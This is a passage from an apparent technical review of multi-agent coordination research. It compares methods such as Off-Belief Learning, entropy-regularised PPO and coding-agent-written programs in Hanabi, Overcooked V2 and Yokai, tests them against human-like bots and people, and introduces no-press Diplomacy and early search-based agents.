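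One remedy is to agree on a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with the same fixed function and keeps the highest-scoring one. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with such a rule is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it, in which designers share an algorithm but no labels. But their tie-breaking function was a neural network with random weights, and designers who can agree on that could almost as well agree on a code. They concluded that the formal problem does not capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination, and proposed that designers should share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They conceded that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

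### Off-Belief Learning: controlling what past actions mean

Off-Belief Learning deals with private codes by controlling how players interpret one another's past actions. It starts from a reference policy, π₀, and trains a new policy, π₁. At every turn, the player assumes that everyone has followed π₀ up to now and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value of an action a to a player who has observed h is

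Q(a | h) = E_τ∼B₀(h) [score from taking a after τ, with everyone following π₁ afterwards].

Here τ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and B₀(h) gives the probability of each history if everyone has followed π₀. The new policy then favours actions with higher values:

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | h)/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly it does so. As T approaches zero, the player almost always takes the best action.

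The usual reference policy acts completely at random. A random player's choices reveal nothing about what that player has seen, so only the direct results of an action count as evidence. In the cat-and-dog game, Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would have turned it on equally often for either pet. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he takes the 1 point. Alice can foresee this, and she knows Bob will guess correctly if he sees the pet, so she reveals it and they earn 7. In the original version, where revealing the pet takes 5 points off the score, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that all their first-level agents revealed it and scored 5 with one another.

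A first-level Hanabi player takes a hint of "green" to mean only that the card is green. The player still gives useful hints, because partners will act on the facts they learn. A second-level player interprets hints as if they came from a first-level player. Since first-level players tend to point out useful cards, the second-level player can infer that the green card is probably worth playing. The third and fourth levels build on this in the same way. Conventions return, but each develops from behaviour at the level below rather than from accidents in a training run.

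Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that for any reference policy and any T above zero, there is exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The value of a final move depends only on the fixed beliefs and the rules, and the value of an earlier move also depends on later moves, which are already determined. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy. They also proved that each new level scores at most t_max·T/e below its reference policy, where t_max is the maximum number of turns and e is about 2.718. This possible loss approaches zero as T does.

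The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. If two drivers choose a side of the road at the same moment, there are no past actions to interpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Designers can avoid this by treating one driver as moving first, unseen by the other, but the order they pick may change the result.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. In Hanabi, a neural network first learns to predict a player's hidden hand from games played with the reference policy. During training, the software samples a possible hand from these predictions, applies the player's action to a game with that hand, and simulates the partner's reply. The designers therefore need a simulator that they can set to any position. Each level needs its own prediction network and policy. When Forkel and colleagues reimplemented the method, one two-player run through six levels took more than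 240 hours on a single graphics processor.

The first level averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, which shows that two players can score well in Hanabi with almost no conventions. The player knew the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. The fourth level averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents with the same network averaged 24.14 and 21.77. The cross-play gap was larger with three players, where the fourth level scored 23.02 and Other-Play 17.36. Researchers still use these levels to study conventions, as in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026).

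K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also starts from a random player. The first level is a best response to random play, the second is a best response to the first, and so on. Unlike Off-Belief Learning, K-level reasoning assumes that the partner will keep playing at the lower level. A first-level Alice expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point.

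Hu and colleagues had little success with k-level reasoning in Hanabi in 2020, with cross-play scores below 3. Cui, Hu and colleagues got much better results in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) by changing the training schedule. The fifth level averaged 17.17 in cross-play when they trained the levels one after another, and 22.14 when they trained all five at once. Training them together makes it harder for a level to exploit its partner's quirks, because the partner is still learning and keeps changing. Adding an agent trained to respond well to all the levels raised the score to 23.29. The method used neither known symmetries nor a simulator that can be set to any position.

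### Strong entropy regularisation

Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce compatible agents if their choices stay random enough while they learn. Policy-gradient methods commonly include entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping action choices random. The entropy of a policy π in situation h is

Ent(π(· | h)) = −Σ_a π(a | h) log π(a | h).

It is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, training moves the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, in the direction

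F_α(θ) = ∇J(π_θ) + α E[Σ_t ∇Ent(π_θ(· | h_t))].

The first term raises the score. The second term, weighted by the entropy coefficient α, makes choices more random. After training, the agent plays greedily, always taking its most probable action.

In the cat-and-dog game, a strong entropy bonus can prevent arbitrary codes. Suppose that, by chance, Alice turns the light on slightly more often for cats. Bob then gains by guessing "cat" when the light is on, which rewards Alice for doing it more often, and the light becomes a code for the pet. The bonus pushes both players back towards even odds before this can happen. Revealing the pet doesn't depend on a shared code, so it keeps its advantage. With entropy coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5, every run learned to reveal the pet, and the agents were fully compatible once they played greedily. The coefficients need to be this large here because the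 rewards are large.

The theorem of Forkel and colleagues covers any finite cooperative game of this type, for policies that store a separate number for every action in every situation. It states that there is a finite threshold α′ such that, for every α above it:

- F_α(θ) is zero for exactly one policy;
- this policy is unchanged by every symmetry of the game;
- a learner that follows the exact gradient flow, dθ/dx = F_α(θ), reaches this policy from any starting point.

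Runs above the threshold therefore end with the same policy, so their self-play and cross-play scores are equal. The proof starts from the case without any reward, where the entropy term alone leads to uniformly random play from every starting point. Adding a sufficiently small reward term shifts this end point slightly without creating a second one.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of entropy bonus. Some methods also reward an agent for reaching situations where its later choices will be more random. Forkel and colleagues built a game in which players who match on either of two equivalent actions get an extra round with ten meaningless choices. A bonus for future randomness then gives players a reason to commit to one of the two actions, and raising the coefficient makes this worse.

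An earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that learning with finite steps and noisy gradient estimates would almost surely converge to the same policy. The authors later found a mistake in that part of the proof and could not repair it, so the published correction limits the theorem to the exact gradient flow. They still conjecture that the stronger claim is true. The theorem does not cover real training, which uses finite steps, sampled games and neural networks, so the evidence for the method in Hanabi comes from experiments.

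The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Far above the threshold, the agents play almost at random. Greedy play can recover much of the lost score because the final policy gives higher probabilities, even if only slightly higher, to actions with higher estimated values. However, these values are estimated for a partner who still acts partly at random.

### Results in Hanabi

The table shows average scores from Forkel and colleagues for independent PPO, with greedy play after training. The higher coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

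| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The lower coefficient always gives higher scores in self-play, but four players trained with it in separate runs average less than a third of a point when they play together (cross-play). The higher coefficient lowers two-player self-play scores by only 0.03 points, and those agents play almost as well with partners from other runs as with copies of themselves. The gap between self-play and cross-play is larger with five players, but a network that processes public and private information separately narrowed it to 0.14 points, scoring 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play.

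These averages come from only four or five runs each, and the results at the lower coefficient vary widely. Another set of four two-player runs at 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play, not 15.45. Other settings also matter. PPO evaluates actions partly using the agent's predictions of the final score. When Forkel and colleagues made training rely more on these predictions, with the coefficient still at 0.05, self-play stayed at 24.51 but cross-play averaged only 16.18. They suggest that prediction errors can lead training to favour one of several equivalent actions, which starts an arbitrary code.

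The next table compares the methods on two-player Hanabi. The networks and amounts of training also differ, so the methods alone may not explain small gaps between rows.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Special requirement | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | None for cross-play | Hu and colleagues (2020) |
| Other-Play, with card prediction | 24.14 | 21.77 | Known symmetries | Hu and colleagues (2021) |
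| Other-Play with learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | A pool of trained policies | Muglich and colleagues |
| K-level reasoning with added best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | Several levels trained together | Cui and colleagues |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | A simulator that can start from any position | Hu and colleagues (2021) |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.30 | A simulator that can start from any position | Forkel and colleagues |
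| Independent PPO, α = 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | A well-chosen entropy coefficient | Forkel and colleagues |

Independent PPO with a high coefficient beats the specialised methods here, including a later variant of Off-Belief Learning that had held the two-player record at 24.30. It beats the best of them by only 0.15 points, but it is much simpler and took a little over 40 hours per run, while six levels of Off-Belief Learning took more than 240. With three players, Off-Belief Learning scored 24.47, which is higher than PPO with a standard network (24.28) but lower than PPO with the public-private network (24.55).

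### When cooperation needs a reliable partner

Strong entropy regularisation can fail when a good joint plan depends on the partner acting almost without error. Suppose revealing the pet lowers the payoff by 8 instead of 3. Revealing is still the best plan that avoids an arbitrary code, because it yields 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 1 for ending the game. But if Bob always guesses and is right with probability p, revealing yields 10p − 10(1 − p) − 8 = 20p − 18 on average. This is more than 1 only if p is above 0.95. If revealing lowers the payoff by 3, p only has to be above 0.7.

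At coefficients high enough to prevent codes, Bob's choices during training are too random to meet the stricter requirement, so Alice learns to end the game. She still prefers this when she plays greedily after training. At lower coefficients, the agents go back to incompatible codes. Forkel and colleagues found no coefficient that produced the best compatible policy. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, as defined, would still choose to reveal the pet here, because neither requires Alice to plan for a partner who makes frequent mistakes.

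In a second example, which has no costly signal, two players choose among three actions at the same time. Matching on the first or second action gives a reward of 3, and matching on the third gives 2. The first two are interchangeable, so strangers do best by always choosing the third and earning 2. With a high entropy coefficient, each player instead gives equal probability to the first two actions and less to the third. If both then choose at random between the first two, they average 1.5. The entropy bonus keeps the players from committing to one of the equivalent actions, but they don't learn to avoid both.

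The problem extends beyond toy examples to Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and rearrange them into matching groups. Forkel and colleagues tested a version with nine cards. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only at coefficients so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively, and greedy play did not help. Other training settings might do better.

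## Playing Hanabi with people and by their conventions

Agents that cooperate almost perfectly with one another can still fail with people. Among the methods above, independent PPO with strong entropy regularisation has the best two-player cross-play score. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) also paired these agents with other partners. The agents averaged 24.43 points with agents from other runs, but only 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows a written system of human conventions.

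Strong entropy regularisation makes separate training runs settle on the same conventions, but it does not favour the ones people use. With a low entropy coefficient, PPO agents averaged 15.63 with one another and 13.60 with the bots trained on human games. Raising the coefficient added almost nine points to the first score but did not improve the second. Off-Belief Learning does better with these bots, and its fourth level scores 19.70 with them, but it too scores below 6 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

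Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination* that Off-Belief Learning agents also did badly with AI partners trained by other methods. Further training with the new partner helped, but it took millions of samples of play, far more than a person could supply. Agents trained by plain Q-learning adapted just as quickly in most cases.

### The H-group conventions

The Will-Hanabi bot follows the H-group conventions, which players on the online platform Hanab Live use. The conventions are divided into levels, and the first level contains the basic rules. A player's "chop" is their oldest card that no hint has touched, and it is the card they will discard next by default. Every hint has a focus, which is the chop if the hint touches it and otherwise the newest of the cards touched for the first time.

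A hint whose focus is not the chop normally means "play this card". A hint on the chop can also mean "don't discard this". Players save 5s and 2s this way by naming the rank, and they also save the last copy of any card the team still needs. They try to give hints only about cards that the team will eventually play.

Suppose the red, green and blue stacks are at 3, the yellow stack is at 4 and the purple stack is at 2. Bob has received no hints, and Alice tells him that his second-oldest card is a 4. The hint does not include his oldest card, the chop, so Bob takes it as an instruction to play the 4. The card must then be the red, green or blue 4, and he can play it without knowing which one it is.

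An agent with other conventions might give the same hint about a purple 4, just to tell Bob its rank. Bob would play the card and lose a life. Three such misunderstandings end the game with a score of 0, which is probably why agents that average over 24 points with one another can average 4 or 5 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

### Bots that imitate human players

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues therefore built four bots to stand in for human players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They started from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played on Hanab Live. The players all used H-group conventions, though they mixed and adapted them.

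A neural network first learned to predict each player's next move from what that player had seen. Such imitators are unreliable in positions that people rarely reach, because they have few examples to learn from. When the three-player imitators played with copies of themselves, they lost all three lives in 66% to 76% of games. The researchers then continued training through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitator's choices. The resulting bots lost fewer than 0.4% of games and averaged about 22.8 points with two players and 21.0 with three.

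Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the bots still played like people by having them predict moves in human games that the imitators had not trained on. The two-player bots got 63% right, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitators they came from. The bots gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played. In one game that the researchers annotated move by move, 88% of moves followed the conventions. In a separate experiment, an agent trained without the penalty predicted only 33% of human moves.

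The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge uses these bots as test partners. Entrants may train on 3,079 released human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The bots and the remaining games stay private, so nobody can tune an agent to the bots' quirks. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get one evaluation of 1,000 games for each number of players. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves.

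The table gives average scores for the first entries, which the researchers ran as baselines. Methods that use human data had 1,000 games for each number of players, except in the row for the full dataset.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to 144 saved self-play agents | 14.01 | 11.55 |
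| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitator improved by self-play with a penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitator alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitator, full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| The bots with one another | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In two-player games, Off-Belief Learning used no human data but beat every method limited to 1,000 human games. The best response to an imitator scored three points higher when the imitator learned from the full dataset, so the data limit accounts for much of the best response's shortfall. In three-player games, the language model DeepSeek-R1, choosing each move, had the top score under the limit, 14.62, but it played only 100 games.

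Small differences between Hanabi scores from different papers mean little, because fourth-level Off-Belief Learning agents averaged 21.04 in this evaluation but 19.70 in the tests by Chirra and colleagues.

### Games with real players

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested their agent directly with people. They trained an imitator on about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, a website with players of all levels. The average score in these games was about 16. They then used search to improve the imitator's moves, with a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make. Varying the penalty let them model different players, from strong ones with a weak penalty to more typical ones with a strong penalty.

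The agent learned to play well with this whole range of models, again with a penalty for moves unlike the ones people make. It also searches during the game, mainly to avoid serious mistakes when a partner does something unexpected. The researchers compared it with a simpler agent, an ordinary best response to the original imitator.

The 56 testers were recruited through forums, chat groups and social media. Each tester played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The order was random and the usernames were anonymous. The agents also varied how long they waited before moving, which made them harder to recognise. The testers rated their own skill.

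| Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With human-regularised search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Beginners and intermediate players scored higher with either agent than with a human expert, while experts did best with other experts. Hu and colleagues (2022) suggest that experts can predict one another more easily because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. The human experts had much the same trouble with strangers as the learning agents do. Their average fell from 23.14 with other experts to 9.12 with beginners. The beginners' lack of skill can't fully explain this drop, since they scored over 14 with the agents.

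These averages are imprecise because each pairing played only one game. The standard errors for all 56 testers are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the agents' overall lead over the human experts is uncertain, and the experiment can't show which of the two agents plays better.

A second experiment therefore paid experts $0.60 per point to alternate between the agents for up to 20 games, knowing which one they were playing with. Human-regularised search averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, 32% of them perfect, and the simpler agent averaged 21.21 over 111 games, 23% of them perfect. These differences are suggestive but miss the usual 0.05 threshold, with p-values of 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for perfect games. The researchers could not afford to test the method's three parts separately, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

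### How people rated their partners

People may score well with an AI partner and still not like it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program, without being told which partner they had. The researchers expected Other-Play to do better because it was designed for unfamiliar partners.

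Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well. Most players considered themselves experienced, so beginners might have reacted differently.

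*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger experiment by the same group, with 241 people and eight agents. The team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with unrelated agents, and how often it made moves that looked plainly right or wrong, such as discarding a card it knew to be playable. Researchers are also developing standard questionnaires for such judgements. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) drew partly on 94 people who each played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based bot and a learned bot.

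### Programs written by language models

Chirra and colleagues had coding agents write programs that play Hanabi. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files and run code. Each agent gets the rules and a template, but no internet access or source code for the game. It has two hours to write, test and revise its program.

The language model is told to write a program that will play well with independently written partners, but its only feedback comes from self-play, so it has to judge which of its versions would work best with an unfamiliar partner. Each model does this six times in separate sessions, with differently worded instructions. The finished program plays without further help from the language model.

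One program by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shows how such a player can allow for an unfamiliar partner. It marks cards that its partner seems to be hinting it should play. If one turns out to be unplayable, the program gives such hints less weight, and after a second failure it relies only on their literal content. Before giving a hint, it predicts which card the partner will discard next, with and without the hint, and favours hints that protect an important card.

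In a second condition, the models also received a description of the first level of the H-group conventions, with worked examples. The table shows the two-player results for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two of the earlier methods. When paired with copies of themselves, the bots trained on human games average 23.80 and the Will-Hanabi bot averages 21.05.

| Player | Self-play | Partners from other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
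|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, strong entropy regularisation | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Astra's programs, rules only | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Fable's programs, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Astra's programs, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Fable's programs, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
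| Hybrid, Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid, Fable | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The programs score three to five points less than the trained networks in self-play, but they do far better with the Will-Hanabi bot, even when the models receive only the rules. With the written conventions, the programs come within about a point of the bot's own self-play score. With the bots trained on human games, the conventions slightly improve the scores of Astra's programs and slightly lower those of Fable's. The conventions may not help consistently there because the people those bots imitate mix conventions from several levels.

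The conventions also enabled the finesse, in which one hint leads two players to each play a card. With three players, Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses when they had the conventions and none when they had only the rules. The Will-Hanabi bot completed 48%.

With weaker models, the description had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 5's programs improved their score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 6.02 to 12.79, but their self-play score fell from 16.80 to 11.47. The self-play score of the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 13.82 to 1.54, and their score with the bot did not improve.

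### Training a network towards the program's moves

Chirra and colleagues suspected that the programs fall short in self-play because it is hard to write explicit rules for updating beliefs over a long game. Neural networks can learn this from billions of turns, but they can't read a description of conventions. The hybrid combines the two by training a network through self-play while rewarding it for matching the program's moves. It minimises

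L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ L_code(θ), where L_code(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a_code | h)].

Here L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, with strong entropy regularisation, and π_θ is the network's policy, as before. The second term is small when the network gives a high probability to a_code, the move the program would make after the player has seen h. The weight λ was 0.2, so the network could still choose a different move when that move scored clearly better.

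The hybrid nearly matches the best trained agents in self-play and has the highest scores with both kinds of bot. It scores higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with a copy of itself. The hybrid loses its advantage over the program in larger games. With five players, it averaged 20.03 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while Astra's own programs averaged 20.91.

### Overcooked V2 and Yokai

Chirra and colleagues also tested coding agents on two games in which earlier methods had done badly. In Overcooked V2, two cooks fill a pot with ingredients, put the finished dish on a plate and deliver it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The recipe changes at random, each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and often only one of them can see the recipe.

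The game has six standard kitchens. Two have a button that shows the recipe to both cooks for 5 points. In another two, a cook can work out the recipe by watching which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. In the last two, the cooks must invent signals as they play and learn what the signals mean from whether the deliveries succeed.

In one of these signalling kitchens, ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 points with themselves and −81 with agents from other runs. Other-Play raised the average with agents from other runs only to −3. Fable's programs averaged 174 with themselves and 172 with programs from other runs. Coding agents had the highest cross-play score in all six kitchens.

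One of Astra's programs for this kitchen places a marker on a counter and records which ingredient the partner then adds. If the partner does nothing, the program tries another marker. When the program is the cook and a marker changes halfway through a dish, it treats the change as a correction and revises what it takes the marker to mean. Two such programs can therefore agree on a code during the game, which Other-Play and similar methods do not train agents to do.

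In Yokai, the face-down card game on which strong entropy regularisation worked poorly, players look at cards in secret and can leave hints for each other. They end the game when they believe every colour forms a single group. When a partner has looked at two cards and placed them side by side, one of Astra's programs treats them as probably the same colour, then checks them when it can.

In the nine-card version with perfect memory, Other-Play had the best cross-play score of the earlier methods, at 4.8, while Astra's programs averaged 7.3. With imperfect memory, Other-Play scored 0 even in self-play, while Fable's programs averaged 6.9 in cross-play. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games. In the sixteen-card version, ordinary PPO also scored 0, while both models' programs averaged 8.0 in cross-play.

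Programs by different models also worked well together, and Astra and Fable were the best pairing. The instruction to write programs that suit strangers mattered, because when the researchers asked only for high self-play scores in Overcooked V2, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher when paired with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

### How much the models already knew

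Language models' training data may have included descriptions of these games, which would make the comparison with networks trained from scratch unfair. Chirra and colleagues tested four models for this knowledge. The two Claude models could name all six Overcooked V2 kitchens and the two OpenAI models could name none, but no model could draw any of them exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where Astra's programs averaged 74 and 81 in self-play and 66 and 77 in cross-play. Ordinary PPO averaged 90 and 80 in self-play, but only 31 and 36 in cross-play.

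These tests make it unlikely that the models were reproducing memorized solutions to Overcooked V2. The Hanabi results are harder to interpret, because the models had already learned the H-group conventions well. They scored 83% to 89% on questions about the rules and got 42% to 75% of the worked examples right. A program written from "the rules only" may therefore contain some H-group conventions, which could help explain why Fable's programs averaged 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

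A more general objection is that separate runs of one language model share everything it learned in training, and different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Their programs are therefore less like strangers than two networks that each learned a game from scratch. Chirra and colleagues accept that this shared knowledge may help, but point out that people cooperating with someone new also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. Such knowledge is an advantage for an agent meant to work with people, as long as people share it.

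### What bots cannot show about people

The researchers did not test the programs or the hybrid with human players, and Chirra and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people. Dizdarević and colleagues consider games with people the final test of their bots.

A bot can consider a partner's earlier moves within a game, but it starts the next game unchanged, while people learn between games. In the 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, even though the partner had changed. A bot also has no opinion of its partner, so it can't reveal the kind of dislike that players felt for Other-Play. People can also stop playing with a partner they distrust, regardless of the score.

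The bots also represent a narrow group of players. The two-player games from Hanab Live average 23.09 points, about seven more than those from Board Game Arena, and the Hanab Live players all know the H-group system. High scores with these bots are therefore mainly evidence of how well an agent plays with partners who already use those conventions. Only 14 of the 56 testers whom Hu and colleagues (2022) recruited from the wider public called themselves experts.

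## Diplomacy without messages: negotiating through moves

Players of no-press Diplomacy, like Hanabi partners, communicate only through their moves, but a move that looks like an offer may come from a rival who is preparing to attack.

### The rules

Allan Calhamer's Diplomacy dates from 1959 and is set in Europe before the First World War. The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 land and sea provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. The surviving players can also agree to a draw, and experienced players often do because they join forces to stop anyone from reaching 18.

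Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three, and each power has one unit per centre. Units are armies or fleets. They are all equally strong, and only one can occupy a province. On each turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units and then reveal their orders at the same moment. A unit can:

- hold, which means staying where it is;
- move to a neighbouring province, attacking any unit that is already there;
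- support another unit, which means staying put and adding its strength to that unit's attack or defence;
- convoy an army across the sea, if the unit is a fleet.

Each year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. After the autumn turn, players take over the centres their units occupy, then build or remove units to match their number of centres. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the only element of chance is the draw that assigns the powers at the start.

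### An attack that needs a rival's help

Suppose a German army holds Burgundy, and France has one army nearby, in Paris. If the French army attacks alone, the two sides are equally strong and neither unit moves. But England has an army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, and orders it to support the move from Paris. The attack now has a strength of 2 against 1. The French army enters Burgundy, and the German army has to retreat or disband.

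England gains no territory by supporting the French move, and its army gives up the chance to move. England doesn't need France's consent, but its order must match the move France makes. If the French army goes to Picardy instead, the support has no effect. Without messages, England has to guess which move France will make, and France has to guess whether England will support it.

Germany can save Burgundy by attacking the English army in Belgium from the Ruhr. Even if that attack fails, it cancels the English support, and the French attack is again 1 against 1.

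Defenders may need a rival's help too. In an example from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020), France tries to move from Paris to an empty Burgundy with support from its army in Marseilles, while Germany tries to enter from Munich. Germany can't stop France alone, but Italy can cancel the support by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont.

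### Offers and threats without words

A support order can serve as an offer of peace. Italy's army in Venice and Austria's fleet in Trieste start the game next to each other, and each threatens the other's centre. If Italy orders its army to support the fleet on the first turn, Austria probably doesn't need the help, but it can see that Italy gave up a chance to attack.

Players can also show trust by leaving a border undefended. If France sends its armies to Picardy and Spain on the first turn, Germany can move into Burgundy, which borders both Paris and Marseilles. A more cautious French player can order both armies to Burgundy, so that they block each other and keep the province empty. After a defeat, a unit that retreats towards home looks less threatening than one that retreats to a province beside a rival's centre.

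Some versions of the game accept impossible orders, which do nothing on the board, but players can use them to send messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) gives the example of proposing a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

These signals are public and often ambiguous, and they may be insincere. A player who receives support as a gesture may count on it again next turn and lose a centre when it doesn't come.

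Paquette and colleagues measured how often support for another power mattered in human games. Such support made up about the same share of all support orders in games without messages (14.7%) as in games with private messages (14.4%). But it was about three times as likely to decide whether an attack or defence succeeded in games with messages (23.6% of the time, compared with 7.7%). Some of the support that changed nothing on the board was probably meant as a gesture.

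### Too many combinations to search

A player's complete set of orders for one turn counts as a single action. Each unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with 17 units, the most anyone can have without winning, has roughly 26¹⁷, or 10²⁴, possible actions.

The number of possible turns is the product of the options open to each of the seven players. Anthony and colleagues estimated that the first turn allows about 2 × 10²² combinations of actions, and that a whole game could go about 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. In 21,831 human games, the median for a turn was about 6 × 10⁴⁵ combinations and the maximum about 2 × 10⁶⁴. Looking two typical turns ahead would mean considering the square of the median, about 4 × 10⁹¹. Many combinations lead to the same position, because supporting a move that nobody makes changes nothing, but far too many different outcomes remain to check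 them all.

Simultaneous orders also make the tree search used for chess and Go unsound, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A program has to work out how likely each of its rivals' actions is without seeing their orders, and the rivals' choices depend in turn on what they expect the program to do.

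### The first neural agents

Programmers began writing rule-based Diplomacy bots in the 1980s. Paquette and colleagues later built DipNet, a neural network trained to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games. DipNet takes in the board and the previous turn's orders, then writes its own orders one unit at a time so that each can fit the ones before it.

Researchers usually test a Diplomacy program by playing one copy of it against six copies of another. If the programs are equally strong, the single copy should average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One DipNet won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, the best earlier bot, while one Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets. Further training through self-play did not clearly improve DipNet's overall rating, and it cut the share of DipNet's support for other powers that mattered, from 10.2% to 5.3%.

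Anthony and colleagues improved self-play with best-response policy iteration. For each decision, their program draws a limited number of candidate actions from its network, along with several guesses at what the other players will do. It tests every candidate against the same guesses and picks the one that leads to the best positions on average. The network then learns to imitate these choices, and the process repeats. In the strongest version, the guesses come from all earlier networks, to keep the agent from cycling between strategies.

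One of these agents scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six of the new agents. However, an opponent designed to exploit the new agents could still win up to 48% of its games against six copies. The training also started from a network that imitated people, a step that Bakhtin and colleagues omitted in 2021.

### SearchBot: planning one turn at a time

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which added search during play. Like SPARTA in Hanabi, SearchBot starts from a blueprint policy and changes only the current turn, but it uses the blueprint to forecast what rivals will do, whereas SPARTA's blueprint is an agreement among teammates.

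The blueprint is a network trained to imitate only the players with above-average ratings in 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy. At the start of a turn, it lists the most probable actions for every power, usually five for each unit the power has. A power with three units would then get 15 candidates.

SearchBot uses a play-out to estimate the value of a combination of actions, one for each power. It carries out the orders and simulates the next two or three movement rounds, with every power following the blueprint. The network then predicts each power's final score from the resulting position. Play-outs longer than three or four rounds did not improve the agent's play.

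The predictions use sum-of-squares scoring, a common way to divide the points in a draw. A player i with Cᵢ centres receives

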